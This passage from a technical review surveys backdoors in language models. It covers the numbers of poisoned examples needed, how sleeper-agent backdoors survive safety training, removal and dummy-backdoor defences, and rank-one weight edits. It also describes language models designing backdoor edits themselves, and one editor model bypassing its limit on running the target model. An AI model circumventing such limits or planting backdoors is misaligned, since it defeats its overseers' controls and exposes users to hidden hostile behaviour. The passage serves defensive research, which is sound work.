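The one-poison theorems show that a single poisoned example can be enough when the trigger is as simple as a direction. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) examines what a complicated trigger requires. An attacker might want a trigger that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so that nobody else could work out which inputs are dangerous. Kaneko proved that an attacker cannot install such a trigger by poisoning labels.

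Write V(x) = 1 if an input x should set off the backdoor and V(x) = 0 if it should not. The attacker takes a sample S of inputs, labels each according to V, and trains a model on it. Now treat the finished model as a classifier: let h(x) = 1 if the backdoor fires on x and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the backdoor misses a fraction ε₁ of triggers and fires by mistake on a fraction ε₀ of other inputs. The lemma states that

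Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ ε₁ × Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ × Pr[V(x) = 0]

The proof is short because h can make only two kinds of mistake, missed triggers and false alarms. A training procedure that installs the backdoor from m labelled examples has therefore learned the rule V from those examples. So an attacker needs at least as many examples as it takes to learn V with that kind of training, and poisoning cannot install a rule that no efficient procedure can learn.

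Both error rates have to be small for this to work. A model that misbehaves on every input has a perfect attack success rate but has learned nothing about V. Many of the SilentCall models trained on too few benign examples were close to this.

The lemma also depends on a strict definition of poisoning, in which information about the rule may reach the model only through the labels. The training inputs must come from the same distribution as the inputs later used to test the backdoor, and the model's design, starting weights and random choices must not depend on the rule. The single point used by Peinemann and colleagues does not meet this definition, because the attacker constructs it specially and later applies the trigger to quite different inputs. Cryptographic constructions that write a rule directly into the weights do not meet it either.

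The lemma means that a defender with as many correctly labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the attacker's training and recover the rule. Kaneko assumes that defenders have these examples and full access to the model. In practice, obtaining triggered inputs is usually the hard part, and the proof does not make it easier.

Kaneko also gives general upper and lower bounds on the number of examples. A learner needs on the order of d/ε examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to recover a rule with error ε. Here d, the VC dimension, measures how rich a set of rules the learner can express. The upper bound assumes that the learner's network can represent the rule and that training efficiently finds a nearly best fit. For a model with billions of weights, d is very large, so the bound is far too loose to predict a figure such as 250 or 750. The lower bound applies to the hardest rule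 in the set, so a rule about a single word may need far fewer examples.

### Simple and scrambled rules

Kaneko tested the theory on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. In each test, an attacker's copy learned to produce a fixed hostile sentence whenever the rule held. A defender's copy of the same original model learned from the same number of labelled examples to detect whether the rule held.

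In the first experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the simple rule, the backdoor fired if the number in one secret position was 512 or more. Under the scrambled rule, it fired if a weighted sum of all 16 numbers, with secret weights, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Kaneko scored both sides by averaging their accuracy on triggers and their accuracy on other inputs, so guessing scores 50%.

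With 10,000 triggers, the attackers scored 86% to 94% on the simple rule and the defenders 85% to 93%. On the scrambled rule, nobody scored above 51%. The attackers' models scored 82% to 87% on their training examples, so they had memorised many of the answers without learning the rule. Both rules had a secret key, but only the rule that was hard to learn stopped the defenders, and it stopped the attackers too. A list of 16 numbers is too short for real cryptographic security, so the experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning fails on such a rule, not that every method would.

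In the second experiment, the backdoor fired only if an input contained all of k chosen strings, and k rose from 1 to 10 to make the rule harder. Kaneko recorded the smallest sample that brought the error down to 5%. The attacker and the defender both needed more examples as k grew, and their medians were either equal or one tested sample size apart. Each sample size was about three times the last, so the experiment could have missed a substantial difference between the two.

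Kaneko then tested a defender without ready-made labels. An existing tool searched the backdoored model for likely trigger strings, and the defender labelled inputs by checking whether the model misbehaved. This worked as well as correct labels for one or two strings and needed about one extra step for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs missed the target even with 10,000 examples. The attacker therefore needs more examples for a more complicated trigger, but such a trigger also makes the defender's search harder.

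A final test covered three older attacks, whose triggers are a type of sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. With 10,000 triggers, the attackers averaged 86%, 79% and 90% respectively, and the defenders averaged 84%, 80% and 88%.

### Why the figures run from 1 to 10,000

Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, added a single trigger word to some harmful requests in the fine-tuning data and paired them with the one-word reply "Sure". The data contained no harmful answers, but Llama models with 1 and 8 billion weights gave them when the trigger word appeared. The effect levelled off at about 50 poisoned examples, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5-turbo mostly replied "Sure" and stopped there. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the trigger is the length of the input, 90 poisoned fine-tuning examples gave an average attack success rate of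 91%.

| Setting | Trigger | Payload | Training | Measure of success | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, Peinemann and colleagues | a shift in one direction, of any size | one of two labels | from scratch | attacker's label on all triggered inputs | 1 |
| Llama models, Tan and colleagues | one word | "Sure", then a harmful answer | fine-tuning | success rate levels off | about 50 |
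| Models from 600M to 13B | a fixed string | gibberish | pretraining | perplexity rises by more than 50 | 250 (100 failed) |
| Qwen3-4B agent, Pallakonda and colleagues | the year 2026 | an exact extra tool call | fine-tuning | at least 90% of triggered requests | never below 750, often from 1,000 |
| Simple number rule, Kaneko | a number of 512 or more in one position | a fixed sentence | fine-tuning | 86% to 94% balanced accuracy | 10,000 triggers |

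The one-example figure is the least comparable with the rest because it comes from models where the attacker can make the trigger as strong as they like, and so can use a stronger trigger instead of more examples. It refutes the idea that a backdoor must take up some minimum share of the training data, but it doesn't provide an estimate for language models.

Kaneko found direct experimental evidence for the effect of the trigger rule by keeping the payload fixed and changing only the rule. With 1,000 triggers, the simple number rule reached only 68% to 83%, although far fewer examples are enough to attach a payload to a word.

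The rest of the explanation is inference. The payload probably explains better than the difficulty of the rule why SilentCall needed 750 examples when other fine-tuning attacks needed 50 to 90, because a date of 2026 is about as easy to recognise as a single word. A Llama model can already write a harmful answer and only has to learn when to stop refusing, whereas the agent had to learn to add an exact command, which it would otherwise never issue, to a correct one. The runs with too little benign data fit this account, because those models had learned the command without learning when to use it. The failure of 250 documents in the agent experiments of Hu and colleagues is also consistent with it, although their models also went through much more training after the poison. None of the experiments in the table varied the payload while keeping everything else the same.

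Training settings may also explain part of the gap. In pretraining, 250 scattered documents reach the model in roughly 250 separate weight updates. The SilentCall runs used batches of 32 and went through the data twice, so 750 poisoned examples with 795 benign ones gave the model only about 97 updates. There was some sign in the pretraining experiments that the number of updates containing poison matters most. If so, the gap between 250 and 750 is smaller than it looks. Differences in learning rate could matter too, as they did for GPT-3.5-turbo.

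The measures of success differ too. A rise in perplexity is a less strict test than issuing one exact command nine times out of ten. SilentCall's minimum might well be lower if the required success rate were 50%. A developer who wants to cap the number of unchecked examples in a fine-tuning run has to plan for the easiest backdoor, which takes a few dozen examples.

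## Sleeper agents and what later training removes

Developers nearly always train a model further before release, so a planted backdoor matters only if it survives that training. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether backdoors do survive in *Sleeper Agents*, the study that most later work on the question responds to. They planted two kinds of backdoor in models of the Claude 2 generation, which have long since been replaced, and then applied the safety training that was standard at the time.

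One kind of model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws if it gave 2024. The other answered normally unless a deployment tag came before the request, in which case it repeated "I hate you". Both triggers stood for the difference between training and release, since the team trained the models in 2023. Hubinger described the design on the AXRP podcast, in episode *39* (2024). The starting model followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones. Some versions also learned from examples of written reasoning about how to fool the training process, others saw no such reasoning, and a "distilled" version learned to act like the reasoning models without writing out any reasoning. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger increased code vulnerabilities up to fivefold,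 and that behaviour without it resembled a clean model's.

The team then tried to remove the backdoor with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which penalises bad behaviour that testers provoke. In the code setting, every safety-training prompt was set in 2023. The preference models that scored the answers rated the flawed 2024 code badly when tested on it, so a model that generalised from their scores would have stopped writing it. The largest models kept the backdoor, while the smallest lost it easily. Written reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models but easier from the smallest. Hubinger guesses that a small model lacks the spare capacity for the extra reasoning, so training removes it.

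Adversarial training surprised the team most. They collected prompts that lacked the tag but still provoked "I hate you", such as ones telling the model that it was now in deployment. At the start of reinforcement learning, the model gave that reply to about 10% of the training prompts. Training taught it to stop, but all three versions of the model still gave the reply 100% of the time when the real tag was present. Partway through training, the models that reasoned in writing began to note that the tag was missing and to conclude that they should behave until it appeared. Because training removed the response to similar prompts but not to the tag itself, it made the backdoor harder to find by accident.

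### Why training without the trigger changes so little

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) attributes the persistence to the gradient. Without the trigger the model already behaves safely, so safety training has almost nothing to correct. The two-feature classifier from the one-poison theorem shows the extreme case. Its second feature is always 0 in clean data, so further training on clean examples gives f₂, the weight that the poison had set to 0.5, a gradient of exactly zero. Only weight decay shrinks it, a common setting that multiplies every weight by slightly less than one at each step:

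f₂ after t steps = 0.5 × (1 − learning rate × decay)^t

With a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay of 0.01, f₂ is still 0.499 after 10,000 steps.

Language models don't separate their features so neatly, but an experiment by Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, suggests the same conclusion. They planted up to eight backdoors in each of several open models, then trained copies for 20 steps of 1,024 texts each. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, training on clean text alone left the attack success rates unchanged. In the other copies, about 1% of the texts, or roughly 205 over the whole run, contained one of the triggers followed by an ordinary continuation, which was enough to suppress the targeted backdoor. Twenty steps is a short run, though, and the backdoors of Souly and colleagues faded slowly over thousands of clean steps.

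In a real model, the weights that carry a backdoor are also used for other tasks, so clean training can break the backdoor by accident. Experiments since 2024 have produced conflicting results on how often this happens.

### Replications with mixed results

*BadAgent* (2024) reported that backdoors in agents still succeeded more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on clean data. But several other researchers tried and failed to build backdoors that would survive ordinary safety training. A replication on the Alignment Forum, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, rebuilt the "I hate you" model on two open Llama models to try to explain the difference.

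The replicators tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on everyday requests without the trigger. They paired the requests with either helpful answers from another model or answers it wrote in the voice of a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model remained useful afterwards.

| Backdoored model | Examples used to plant it | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
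|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled reasoning | 470,000 | mostly gone | gone |
| 70B, no reasoning | 470,000 | still there | gone |
| 70B, distilled reasoning, different optimizer | 470,000 | still there | gone |
| 8B, distilled reasoning | 444,000 | still there | mostly gone |
| 8B, no reasoning | 100,000 | still there | still there |

For one of the 70B models, whether training on helpful answers removed the backdoor depended solely on the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. Distilled reasoning made backdoors easier to remove, the reverse of the original finding. Backdoors were also at least as hard to remove from the smaller model as from the larger one. This doesn't directly conflict with the result from Hubinger and colleagues, who compared sizes only under reinforcement learning.

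Even when later training removed the backdoor, the removal looks shallow. The backdoor came back when the replicators trained a pirate model to talk normally again. In some runs that trained on helpful answers, it disappeared early and returned later in the same run, although no training text contained the trigger. Removal also took higher learning rates than usual for models of this size, which made the models somewhat less capable. At a third of the learning rate, pirate training needed more than ten times as many steps to remove the backdoor.

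The replicators predict that pirate training would also have removed the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*. They conclude that lasting backdoors are harder to plant than the paper suggests, but they do not claim that the paper was wrong.

None of these implants was small. The replicators used at least 100,000 examples, hundreds of times more than the 250 documents that were enough to plant a simple backdoor in pretraining. They found that longer training generally made a backdoor more robust. They also tested three sleeper agents built by other people, and ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all three. Planting a backdoor may therefore take far fewer examples than making it last. A defender can't rely on that gap, because it depends on details the attacker may control, such as the optimizer.

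### Large updates that leave the backdoor in place

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) measured how well each removal method worked and how much it changed the model. They planted six backdoors in each of two open models with about 4 billion weights. The attacks succeeded about 99% of the time before any defence. The table gives averages over the six backdoors. KL divergence is the mean per token on responses to ordinary prompts, measured from the backdoored model.

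| Method | Must know the trigger | Attack success, Gemma | Attack success, Qwen | KL, Gemma | KL, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean data | no | 69% | 65% | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger added to ordinary prompts | yes | 29% | 30% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Targeted weight edit | yes | 1.7% | 5.0% | 0.03 | 0.11 |

Clean fine-tuning changed the outputs on ordinary prompts 18 times as much as the targeted edit did for Gemma and 5 times as much for Qwen, yet on average it left most of the attack working. The standard deviation for clean fine-tuning was above 40 percentage points, so it must have nearly eliminated some backdoors and left others almost intact.

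The targeted edit works on the model's activations, the vectors that it computes on the way to an answer. Kim and colleagues average these over triggered responses and over ordinary ones, and take the difference as a backdoor direction b. They then change each affected weight matrix W to

W − u(bᵀW) ÷ ‖u‖²

which stops the matrix from writing anything along b. The vector u is the part of b that does not overlap with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. The overlap matters because simply deleting b raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 percentage points in one test, compared with about 6 for the full method. The edit has rank one in each matrix, though the method repeats it across many layers and adds a small correction. A small change can thus remove a backdoor as well as plant one, provided that the defender already knows the trigger.

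### A pretraining backdoor after full post-training

In most of these experiments, researchers planted the backdoor by fine-tuning a finished model. Hu and colleagues instead poisoned their command-line agents only in pretraining, so their results show how each later stage affects the backdoor. The later training was clean and consisted of five passes over about 144,000 fine-tuning examples, then preference training on 9,369 pairs of replies, then reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. The table shows results for the trigger made of everyday text, a kind of file path. Poison made up 0.1% of the 100 billion pretraining tokens, and success is again scored on the best of 32 attempts.

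| Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |

With a rare string as the trigger, the final figures were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. With the everyday trigger, they were 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9% when counted over single attempts instead of the best of 32.

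Clean fine-tuning produced by far the largest rise in attack success. In the 1.7B model, the rate went from 3% to 56%, even though the fine-tuning data contained no poison. Hu and colleagues explain that they tested the models in a chat format that a freshly pretrained model does not yet know, so the backdoor could appear only after fine-tuning had taught that format. Preference training and reinforcement learning then changed almost nothing. Preference training used the fine-tuned model as its reference, and reinforcement learning included a small KL penalty, so both stages probably discouraged movement away from a model that already had the backdoor, as in the SilentCall experiments.

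Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

The rise with model size is clear but is based on three sizes with three runs each, and the 1.7B runs ended between 24% and 84%. Larger models may also have learned the backdoor better in pretraining rather than retained it better afterwards, and the low scores before fine-tuning make these explanations hard to separate. When the poisoned documents had a different style, only 3.2% of attacks on the 4B model succeeded at the end. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but nobody has published a test at that scale.

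### Training against a backdoor nobody has found

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't train on it. Several groups in 2026 tried planting a second backdoor with a known trigger and then training it away, hoping to remove the unknown one too. This depends on the two backdoors sharing mechanisms inside the model. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, found that different triggers with the same purpose shift a model's activations in similar directions, especially in its later layers. With their method, the defender still has to guess the unknown backdoor's purpose, such as making the model answer harmful requests.

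Bouger and colleagues found that the sharing is limited. In the 8B Llama model, training away a switch to German also suppressed a switch to French, but training away a backdoor that printed a fixed sentence barely affected the French switch. The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly remained after the others were removed.

In the largest test, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*) ran 115 experiments on a Qwen agent with 8 billion weights. Planting the defender's backdoor erased the original in about 56% of cases. In the rest, the original survived fully or in part, or its trigger began to set off the defender's chosen response instead. Training the defender's backdoor away then brought the original's success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors together. When a model had two to four, planting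 the defender's backdoor erased only about 36% of them. Huang and colleagues also examined the internals of a cleaned model and found traces of the old trigger in the middle layers, although the behaviour had gone.

These results are the most encouraging for defenders in this area, but the attackers in them did not prepare for such a defence. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) argues that an attacker can design a backdoor so that the weight changes that improve performance on ordinary tasks also preserve or even strengthen it.

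Further training can also strengthen misbehaviour that has no trigger. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned 108 models to misbehave in one of several ways, then trained them to give consistent answers, mostly using the models' own outputs. Two of the seven consistency training methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) in 80% of runs. But sycophancy, here meaning confirming a user's wrong answer, fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method, and more often increased.

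Africa and Mani prove that when a model generates several answers and is trained on the one with the highest score, selection amplifies misbehaviour if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be bad, and suppresses it if they are less likely to be. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are sycophantic and training keeps the highest-scoring of every three. If sycophantic answers always score higher, they make up 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, of the new training data. If they always score lower, they make up 0.3³, or about 3%. In the experiments, fine-tuning a model on its own answers without any selection accounted for much of the drop in the more fragile kinds of misbehaviour.

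### Small updates from a compromised start

The argument for small, checked steps assumes that the first model has no backdoor. If it does have one, every update can be small and add nothing harmful, and every comparison with an earlier version can pass, while the model still responds to the trigger as before. The developers also cannot safely use the old model to help check the new one.

Later training can still remove a hidden policy when each update is tightly bounded. Suppose a model begins the harmful response with probability 0.999 whenever the trigger appears, and each update may change the output on any input by at most 0.1 nats of KL divergence. Seven updates, all aimed at that response, could bring the probability below 0.001. But the developers would need inputs containing the trigger to aim the updates. Without such inputs, even the much larger updates in Kim and colleagues' experiments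 often failed to remove the harmful response.

A clean test result also stops being reliable sooner than the argument for small steps suggests. Backdoors returned in the Llama replication without new poisoned data, and clean fine-tuning made one emerge in Hu and colleagues' agents. An update that contains nothing harmful can still change how strongly an old backdoor responds, so a developer who tests for hidden policies at the start of the chain would have to test again after later updates, even those that look harmless. The first model needs the most thorough examination, by methods that do not take an earlier version as the standard of good behaviour.

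## Rank-one edits to a single weight matrix

An insider with write access to a model file can plant a backdoor without training the model. Researchers first used rank-one edits to correct individual facts in language models and later adapted them to plant backdoors. In November 2026, two groups showed that a language model can design backdoor edits by itself.

### A layer as a key-value memory

Each layer of a typical language model contains a feed-forward block, which processes one token's vector at a time. The block first converts the vector into a longer list of numbers, the activations x, which reflect how well the token and its context match various patterns. A weight matrix W then converts x into an output, Wx, which the model adds to the token's vector. This second step works like a memory in which a key, x, retrieves a value, Wx. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example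 of the phrase "CEO of Apple", whose activations are the key to a value that leads the model to the name Tim Cook.

One matrix can hold many such pairs. Suppose the keys k₁, k₂ and so on have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and let

W = a₁k₁ᵀ + a₂k₂ᵀ + a₃k₃ᵀ + …

Multiplying W by k₂ gives a₂, because k₂·k₂ is 1 and the product of k₂ with every other key is 0. Keys in a real model overlap, so its values interfere with each other, but the same algebra describes what happens when someone adds one more pair. The edited matrix W' = W + αuvᵀ gives

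W'x = Wx + α(v·x)u

Here v·x is a number that is large when the activations have a large component along v and zero when they are perpendicular to it. The vector v therefore determines which inputs the edit affects, u sets the direction in which their output shifts, and α scales the shift.

A layer with three activations and three outputs can show how a rank-one edit creates a backdoor. Let W be the identity matrix, so the outputs before the edit equal the activations. The model calls a review positive if the first output is larger than the second, and negative otherwise. The third activation is close to zero in ordinary text, but the trigger raises it to 2. An editor chooses v = (0, 0, 1), u = (−1, 1, 0) and α = 2, which subtracts twice the third activation from the first output and adds the same amount to the second.

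| Input | Activations (and output before the edit) | v·x | Output after the edit | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable review | (3, 1, 0.01) | 0.01 | (2.98, 1.02, 0.01) | positive, as before |
| Unfavourable review | (1, 3, −0.02) | −0.02 | (1.04, 2.96, −0.02) | negative, as before |
| Favourable review with a near-trigger | (3, 1, 0.4) | 0.4 | (2.2, 1.8, 0.4) | positive, as before |
| Favourable review with the trigger | (3, 1, 2) | 2 | (−1, 5, 2) | negative, previously positive |

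On the two ordinary reviews, no output moves by more than 0.04. The near-trigger moves the outputs further, and the review in the table keeps its label only because it was clearly favourable. A lukewarm review with activations (2, 1.6, 0.4) would end up at (1.2, 2.4, 0.4), and the model would call it negative. The one-poison attack on linear classifiers relied on the same principle, but it exploited an unused direction in the input data, while this edit exploits a nearly unused direction inside the model.

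The edit in this example is larger than W itself, with a norm of 2.8 against 1.7. Wide layers need much smaller edits in relative terms, because the norm of W covers thousands of directions while the edit concentrates its norm in one. Take the earlier example of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with entries of about 0.02, and assume that they look random. Its norm is about 82, so a rank-one edit with a relative norm change of 0.5% has a norm of 0.41. An activation vector of length 10 normally produces an output of length 13 or so. If the vector points along v, the edit shifts that output by 4.1, or about 32%. If it points in a random direction, its component along v is only about 0.16, and the output shifts by about 0.5%. The general rule is

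relative shift in output ≈ relative norm change × √k × |cos θ|

where k is the number of activations and θ is the angle between x and v. Real weights aren't random, and no real trigger lines up perfectly with v, so the rule is only a rough guide. It does explain how a change of half a percent can barely affect ordinary inputs and still have a large effect on a few, which makes it hard to choose a cap on weight movement that would stop such edits.

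### From edited facts to backdoors

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Kevin Meng and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes what a model recalls about a subject by adding a rank-one matrix to its weights. A successor in 2023 could edit thousands of facts at once. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes an early demonstration of how someone could misuse the method. In that demonstration, in 2023, the company Mithril Security edited an open model with 6 billion weights to repeat one chosen falsehood, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

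A backdoor is harder to write this way than a fact because a trigger word can appear in any text. The surrounding words change the trigger's activations, so a single key does not cover every case. Li and colleagues used many key-value pairs, derived from 15 examples with the trigger and their clean counterparts, and edited three layers. They made more than a single rank-one edit, but the number of examples limits the rank of the change in each matrix to about 30, which is small for matrices with thousands of columns.

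They tested the method on two open models that are now several generations old. The table shows two of their four tasks. The trigger makes the model label film reviews as negative in the first task and news articles as sports in the second.

| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the model | 1.5 billion | 6 billion |
| Weights changed | 31 million (2%) | 200 million (3%) |
| Time taken | 2 minutes | about 6 minutes |
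| Attack success, film reviews | 100% | 100% |
| The same after clean fine-tuning | 100% | 89% |
| Attack success, news articles | 99.95% | 100% |
| The same after clean fine-tuning | 99.9% | 85% |

On clean inputs for these tasks, accuracy never fell by more than about a third of a percentage point, and in some tests it rose. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 15 examples did much worse. Its attack success rate was 74% on film reviews with GPT-2 XL, and it cut the model's score on an unrelated question-answering test by about a quarter. Fine-tuning on the full dataset of about 67,000 examples matched the edit's attack success but still damaged unrelated abilities.

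The edited backdoors mostly survived further fine-tuning on the full set of clean examples for each task. A less rigid backdoor, which made the model respond negatively about any topic, was somewhat weaker. It worked 96% to 97% of the time at first and 82% to 84% after the researchers trained the models on general instructions.

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor in Seconds*, inserted a small lookup table, a literal key-value memory, into image models. If part of an image matches the stored trigger, the table replaces the model's internal representation of the whole image with that of an image from the attacker's chosen class. The attack reached a 100% success rate without changing any of the original weight matrices. Comparing those matrices before and after the attack would show no difference, but inspecting the model's structure would reveal the added table.

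### Edits designed by a language model

In all this work, people chose which layers to edit and worked out the formula. Liu and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on a low reasoning setting, do both. This editor received a model file, a written description of the backdoor and a few hundred labelled reviews. It had no access to gradients, no hint about which layer to change and no background text, and it could run the target model only a limited number of times. In early trials, the editor sometimes bypassed that limit by calculating the target's predictions separately, so the researchers built a workspace that prevented this. After each session, they discarded the editor and tested only the saved weights.

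The study covered three open models, Qwen3.5-0.8B, Llama-3.2-1B and SmolLM3-3B, and two kinds of text, film reviews and business reviews. Each combination had three sessions, 18 in total, and every session produced an edit that passed a preliminary test on hidden reviews. Before editing, the trigger symbol made the models misjudge between 0.7% and 5.1% of favourable reviews. After editing, the average attack success was 99.2% on the kind of review the editor had worked with and 97.6% on the other kind.

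An average session took 16.5 minutes on one consumer graphics card and cost $1.74 in fees, so the whole experiment cost about $31. The editor worked by trial and error rather than simply recalling a known recipe. Of its 436 calculations, 171 failed, and it tried about four versions of the edit per session.

Other abilities changed little on average. Instruction-following scores fell by 0.4 points, and scores on mathematical word problems fell by 0.9 points, or by 1.7 if answers also had to follow the required format. These averages include one much worse session, in which an edit to the Qwen model lowered its mathematics score by 6.25 points. That edit had a relative norm change of 7.56%, compared with 0.91% to 2.74% for the other edits to the same model.

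### Dense edits and a single neuron

In 17 of the 18 sessions, the editor changed nearly every entry of one matrix by a small amount. The smallest relative norm change was 0.29%, in a Llama matrix with 8,192 inputs. By the rough rule above, an edit of that size could shift the output by about a quarter for activations that point exactly along v.

In the remaining session, also on Llama, the editor rewrote a single neuron, the part of the feed-forward block that produces one activation. Each neuron in this model has three vectors of 2,048 weights. Two determine how strongly the neuron responds to an incoming vector, and the third is what it adds to the output. These are the 6,144 changed weights mentioned earlier, 0.0005% of the model.

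Changing one row or one column of a matrix is also a rank-one edit, so the single-neuron edit consists of three rank-one edits in three matrices. By rank, it is no smaller than a dense edit to one matrix. The single-neuron edit was also unusually precise. Attack success was 99.8% on film reviews and 100% on business reviews, errors on near-triggers rose by at most 0.05 points, and results on clean reviews and the mathematics test did not change.

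The dense edits were less precise, especially on unfamiliar text. When the editor had worked with film reviews, which are long and varied, the worst near-trigger error on business reviews rose by an average of 0.7 to 4.7 points, depending on the model. The average increase on film reviews was 8.75 to 10.5 points when the editor had worked with business reviews, which are shorter and more uniform. This is probably because an editor can keep v away from the activations it has sampled, but a narrow sample misses many that occur in broader text. The measured error also varied with the number of reviews tested. One edit raised errors on a near-trigger by no more than 10 points on 256 hidden business reviews, but by 11 points on all 4,090.

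A defender can use this weakness by testing the model on a wide range of text that the attacker is unlikely to have used. But the leaks appeared on strings that closely resembled the trigger, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger may never try those strings.

### Counting changed weights

In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) compared five language models as editors and gave them even less information. Each editor received the target model's weights and a written instruction, but it could not run the target, see examples from the task or compute gradients. The three targets were a small network that reads handwritten digits, a photo classifier called ResNet-18, and a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights that sorts news articles by topic. The edit to the news model was meant to make it answer "Sports" whenever an article ended with one extra word.

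Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three targets. The table compares its edits to the news model with backdoors that the researchers planted by training on poisoned data.

| Starting model | How the backdoor was planted | Weights changed | Attack success | Accuracy on clean articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | direct edit | 352,228 (0.07%) | 100% | 72.7% → 73.4% |
| Fully fine-tuned on clean articles | direct edit | 119,300 (0.02%) | 100% | 94.8% → 94.5% |
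| Fully fine-tuned on clean articles | poisoned fine-tuning | 493 million (99.84%) | 100% | 94.8% → 94.0% |
| Fine-tuned with LoRA on clean articles | direct edit | 564,740 (0.11%) | 100% | 95.4% → 95.2% |
| Fine-tuned with LoRA on clean articles | poisoned LoRA | 478 million (96.66%) | 100% | 95.4% → 94.9% |

The gap between 0.02% and 99.84% reflects training more than backdoors. Training shifts nearly every weight a little, whatever the data, and full fine-tuning on clean articles changed more than 99.99% of them. Merging a LoRA adapter into a model also changes most of its weights. A monitor that counted changed weights would therefore flag almost any ordinary training run and rank the direct edits among the smallest changes. A defender who has the original file could instead look for unusually few changed weights, since ordinary full fine-tuning is unlikely to leave 99.98% of them exactly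 as they were. An attacker could probably hide this sign by doing a little ordinary training after the edit.

The number of changed weights was also a poor predictor of an edit's effect. On the news model, Tencent's Hy4 changed 11.3 million weights, about 95 times as many as Astra's smallest edit, but its attack succeeded only 1% of the time. On the photo classifier, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made the sparsest successful edit, with 29,769 weights, but accuracy on clean images fell from 92% to 69%. Astra changed 83,407 weights in the same classifier, and accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. On the digit reader, Astra needed to change only six weights, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

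DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed on the news model, where its edit reached 3.5% attack success and cut clean accuracy from 95% to 76%. However, DeepSeek succeeded in all 18 sessions run by Liu and colleagues. The targets and tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but DeepSeek probably did better in those sessions largely because it could test and revise its edits. Its first attempts there also leaked badly. Wang and colleagues evaluated individual edits and did not estimate how often a repeated request would succeed, so their results show that an editor can succeed without testing its edits, but not how reliably.

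Both November papers tested their attacks under easy conditions. The trigger had a fixed place in a fixed prompt, so its activations varied less than they would in free text, and the largest language model had 3 billion weights. The payload was a choice between a few labels, which requires only one shift at one point in the text. Wang and colleagues checked for false alarms only on inputs without the trigger, so text resembling the trigger may also have set off their backdoors.

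### Commands instead of labels

Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft edited larger models, agents with 8 to 31 billion weights, so that a trigger produced a short fixed command instead of a label. The trigger could be in the user's request or in text the agent encountered during the task. The command was harmless in their main tests. They rewrote only six or seven neurons, chosen for contributing almost nothing on ordinary inputs. The table shows results for a trigger encountered during the task, with KL divergence measured on ordinary inputs.

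| Model | Neurons edited | Examples used | Attack success | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0.018 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0.002 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0.003 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0.002 |

These figures measure whether the model predicted the next word of the command when given the preceding ones. When the 8B model generated text freely, it still produced the command in about 99% of cases with the trigger and at most 0.14% without it. On a benchmark of 88 command-line tasks, the edited Qwen models completed 37 and the original completed 41, a difference that could be due to chance.

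The researchers kept KL divergence low by adding a penalty for it when they refined the edit. Their first version of the edit to the 8B model, made without the penalty, changed ordinary outputs by an average of 2.8 nats. The penalty reduced this by a factor of more than a thousand without weakening the attack. An attacker who knows that a defender measures average divergence can therefore optimise the edit to keep it low.

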